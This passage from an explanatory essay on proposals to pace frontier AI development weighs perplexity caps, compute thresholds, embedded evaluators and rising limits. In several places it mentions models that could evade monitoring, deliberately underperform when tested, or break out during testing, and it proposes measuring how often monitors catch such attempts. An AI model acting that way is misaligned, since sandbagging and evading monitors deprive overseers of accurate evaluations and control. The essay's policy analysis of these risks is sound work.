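If the same were true of all frontier models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A gain of ten points would take about 17 months instead of nine. Ivanov thinks this slowdown might still be worthwhile, and may even be the right amount. But he isn't sure that the result applies to the strongest closed models, and companies might improve their other methods faster if those were the only ones left.

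Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Honest companies may also get different scores for the same ability, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, but companies would also need to use the same text. A private sample of OpenAI's code can't serve as a shared test unless OpenAI lets someone else run it. Mowshowitz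 suggests that comparisons within one company's family of models matter most at first.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. For this training, Anthropic uses thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

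He recommends that companies also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica wants people to watch how much of the work of developing models is done by AI, and whether monitoring is improving. These measures are more closely tied to the dangers than perplexity is, but they are harder to define, and a model that could evade monitoring might deliberately do badly when tested.

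A limit on computing power would also have gaps. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered them. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI development, and it is much easier to measure than the ability to deceive a monitor.

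### Who should set the pace?

Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the first limit. They said it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say who would check that companies obeyed the limit, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until companies agree on those details, the proposal can't stop any particular model.

The political scientist David Karpf objects more generally to letting companies decide. Replying to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that its proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. He believes that Amodei is sincere but that commercial ambition comes first, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning that AI was moving too fast.

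Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If AI companies pay them well, the evaluators depend on the companies they assess. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron, whose fraud became one of the best-known cases of failed private auditing.

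Later events partly support each side. METR publicly called part of Anthropic's August risk report "far from adequate", which suggests that it is more independent of Anthropic than Arthur Andersen was of Enron. But Anthropic can require redactions, and no law obliges the company to act on METR's findings.

Amodei also answers some of Karpf's criticism in his November essay, where he calls for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But Karpf had already warned that Anthropic tends to favour regulation that requires others to do what it already does. A legislator could test this by adding a rule that Anthropic doesn't yet follow, such as a fixed limit on absolute risk, and seeing whether the company still supports the bill.

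### Would rising limits bring the problem back?

A speed limit alone would only delay reaching the same total. If models could gain no more than seven points a year, gaining 24 points would take about three and a half years instead of two. That extra time could be very valuable, but the rule would not set a point at which to stop.

OpenAI's plan includes stopping points, but each can be moved. If companies raised a limit because models below it had caused no disaster, small steps would again hide the cumulative risk. A better reason to raise a limit would be passing a test that doesn't get easier over time, such as whether monitors catch at least 99 per cent of deliberate attempts to get past them.

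The proposal to let limits rise with human ability has a subtler weakness, which is that "human ability" is ambiguous. If it means what people can do without AI, it will grow slowly and serve as a nearly fixed baseline. If it includes what people can do with the latest models, every new model will raise it, and the limits on AI will rise too.

Companies would also have to show that their safeguards will work on models beyond the current limit, although they can only test those safeguards on models within it. A company at 0.75 on OpenAI's scale can't directly test its monitoring on a model at 0.70 without building one. It could build the stronger model in strict isolation and test it before anyone uses it for other work. But the limit would then restrict how companies use models, not which models they build, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

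Smaller steps would make each prediction easier, because the next model would be more like the last, but they would also require more predictions. If each decision to raise a limit has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting inadequate safeguards, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten decisions is about 40 per cent. If the companies instead take twenty steps half as large, and the chance of error at each step also halves, the chance of at least one mistake is still about 40 per cent. Halving the step size therefore reduces the total risk only if it cuts the chance of error at each step by more than half.

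Quinn's answer to the self-torturer was to choose a stopping point before the offers begin. For OpenAI's plan, that would mean publishing all the limits now, along with the evidence needed to pass each one and a level that no company may pass without a new public decision. People may have good reasons to change the limits as they learn more about AI, but they should do so before a company has a finished model just above one, because by then every week of delay costs the company money.
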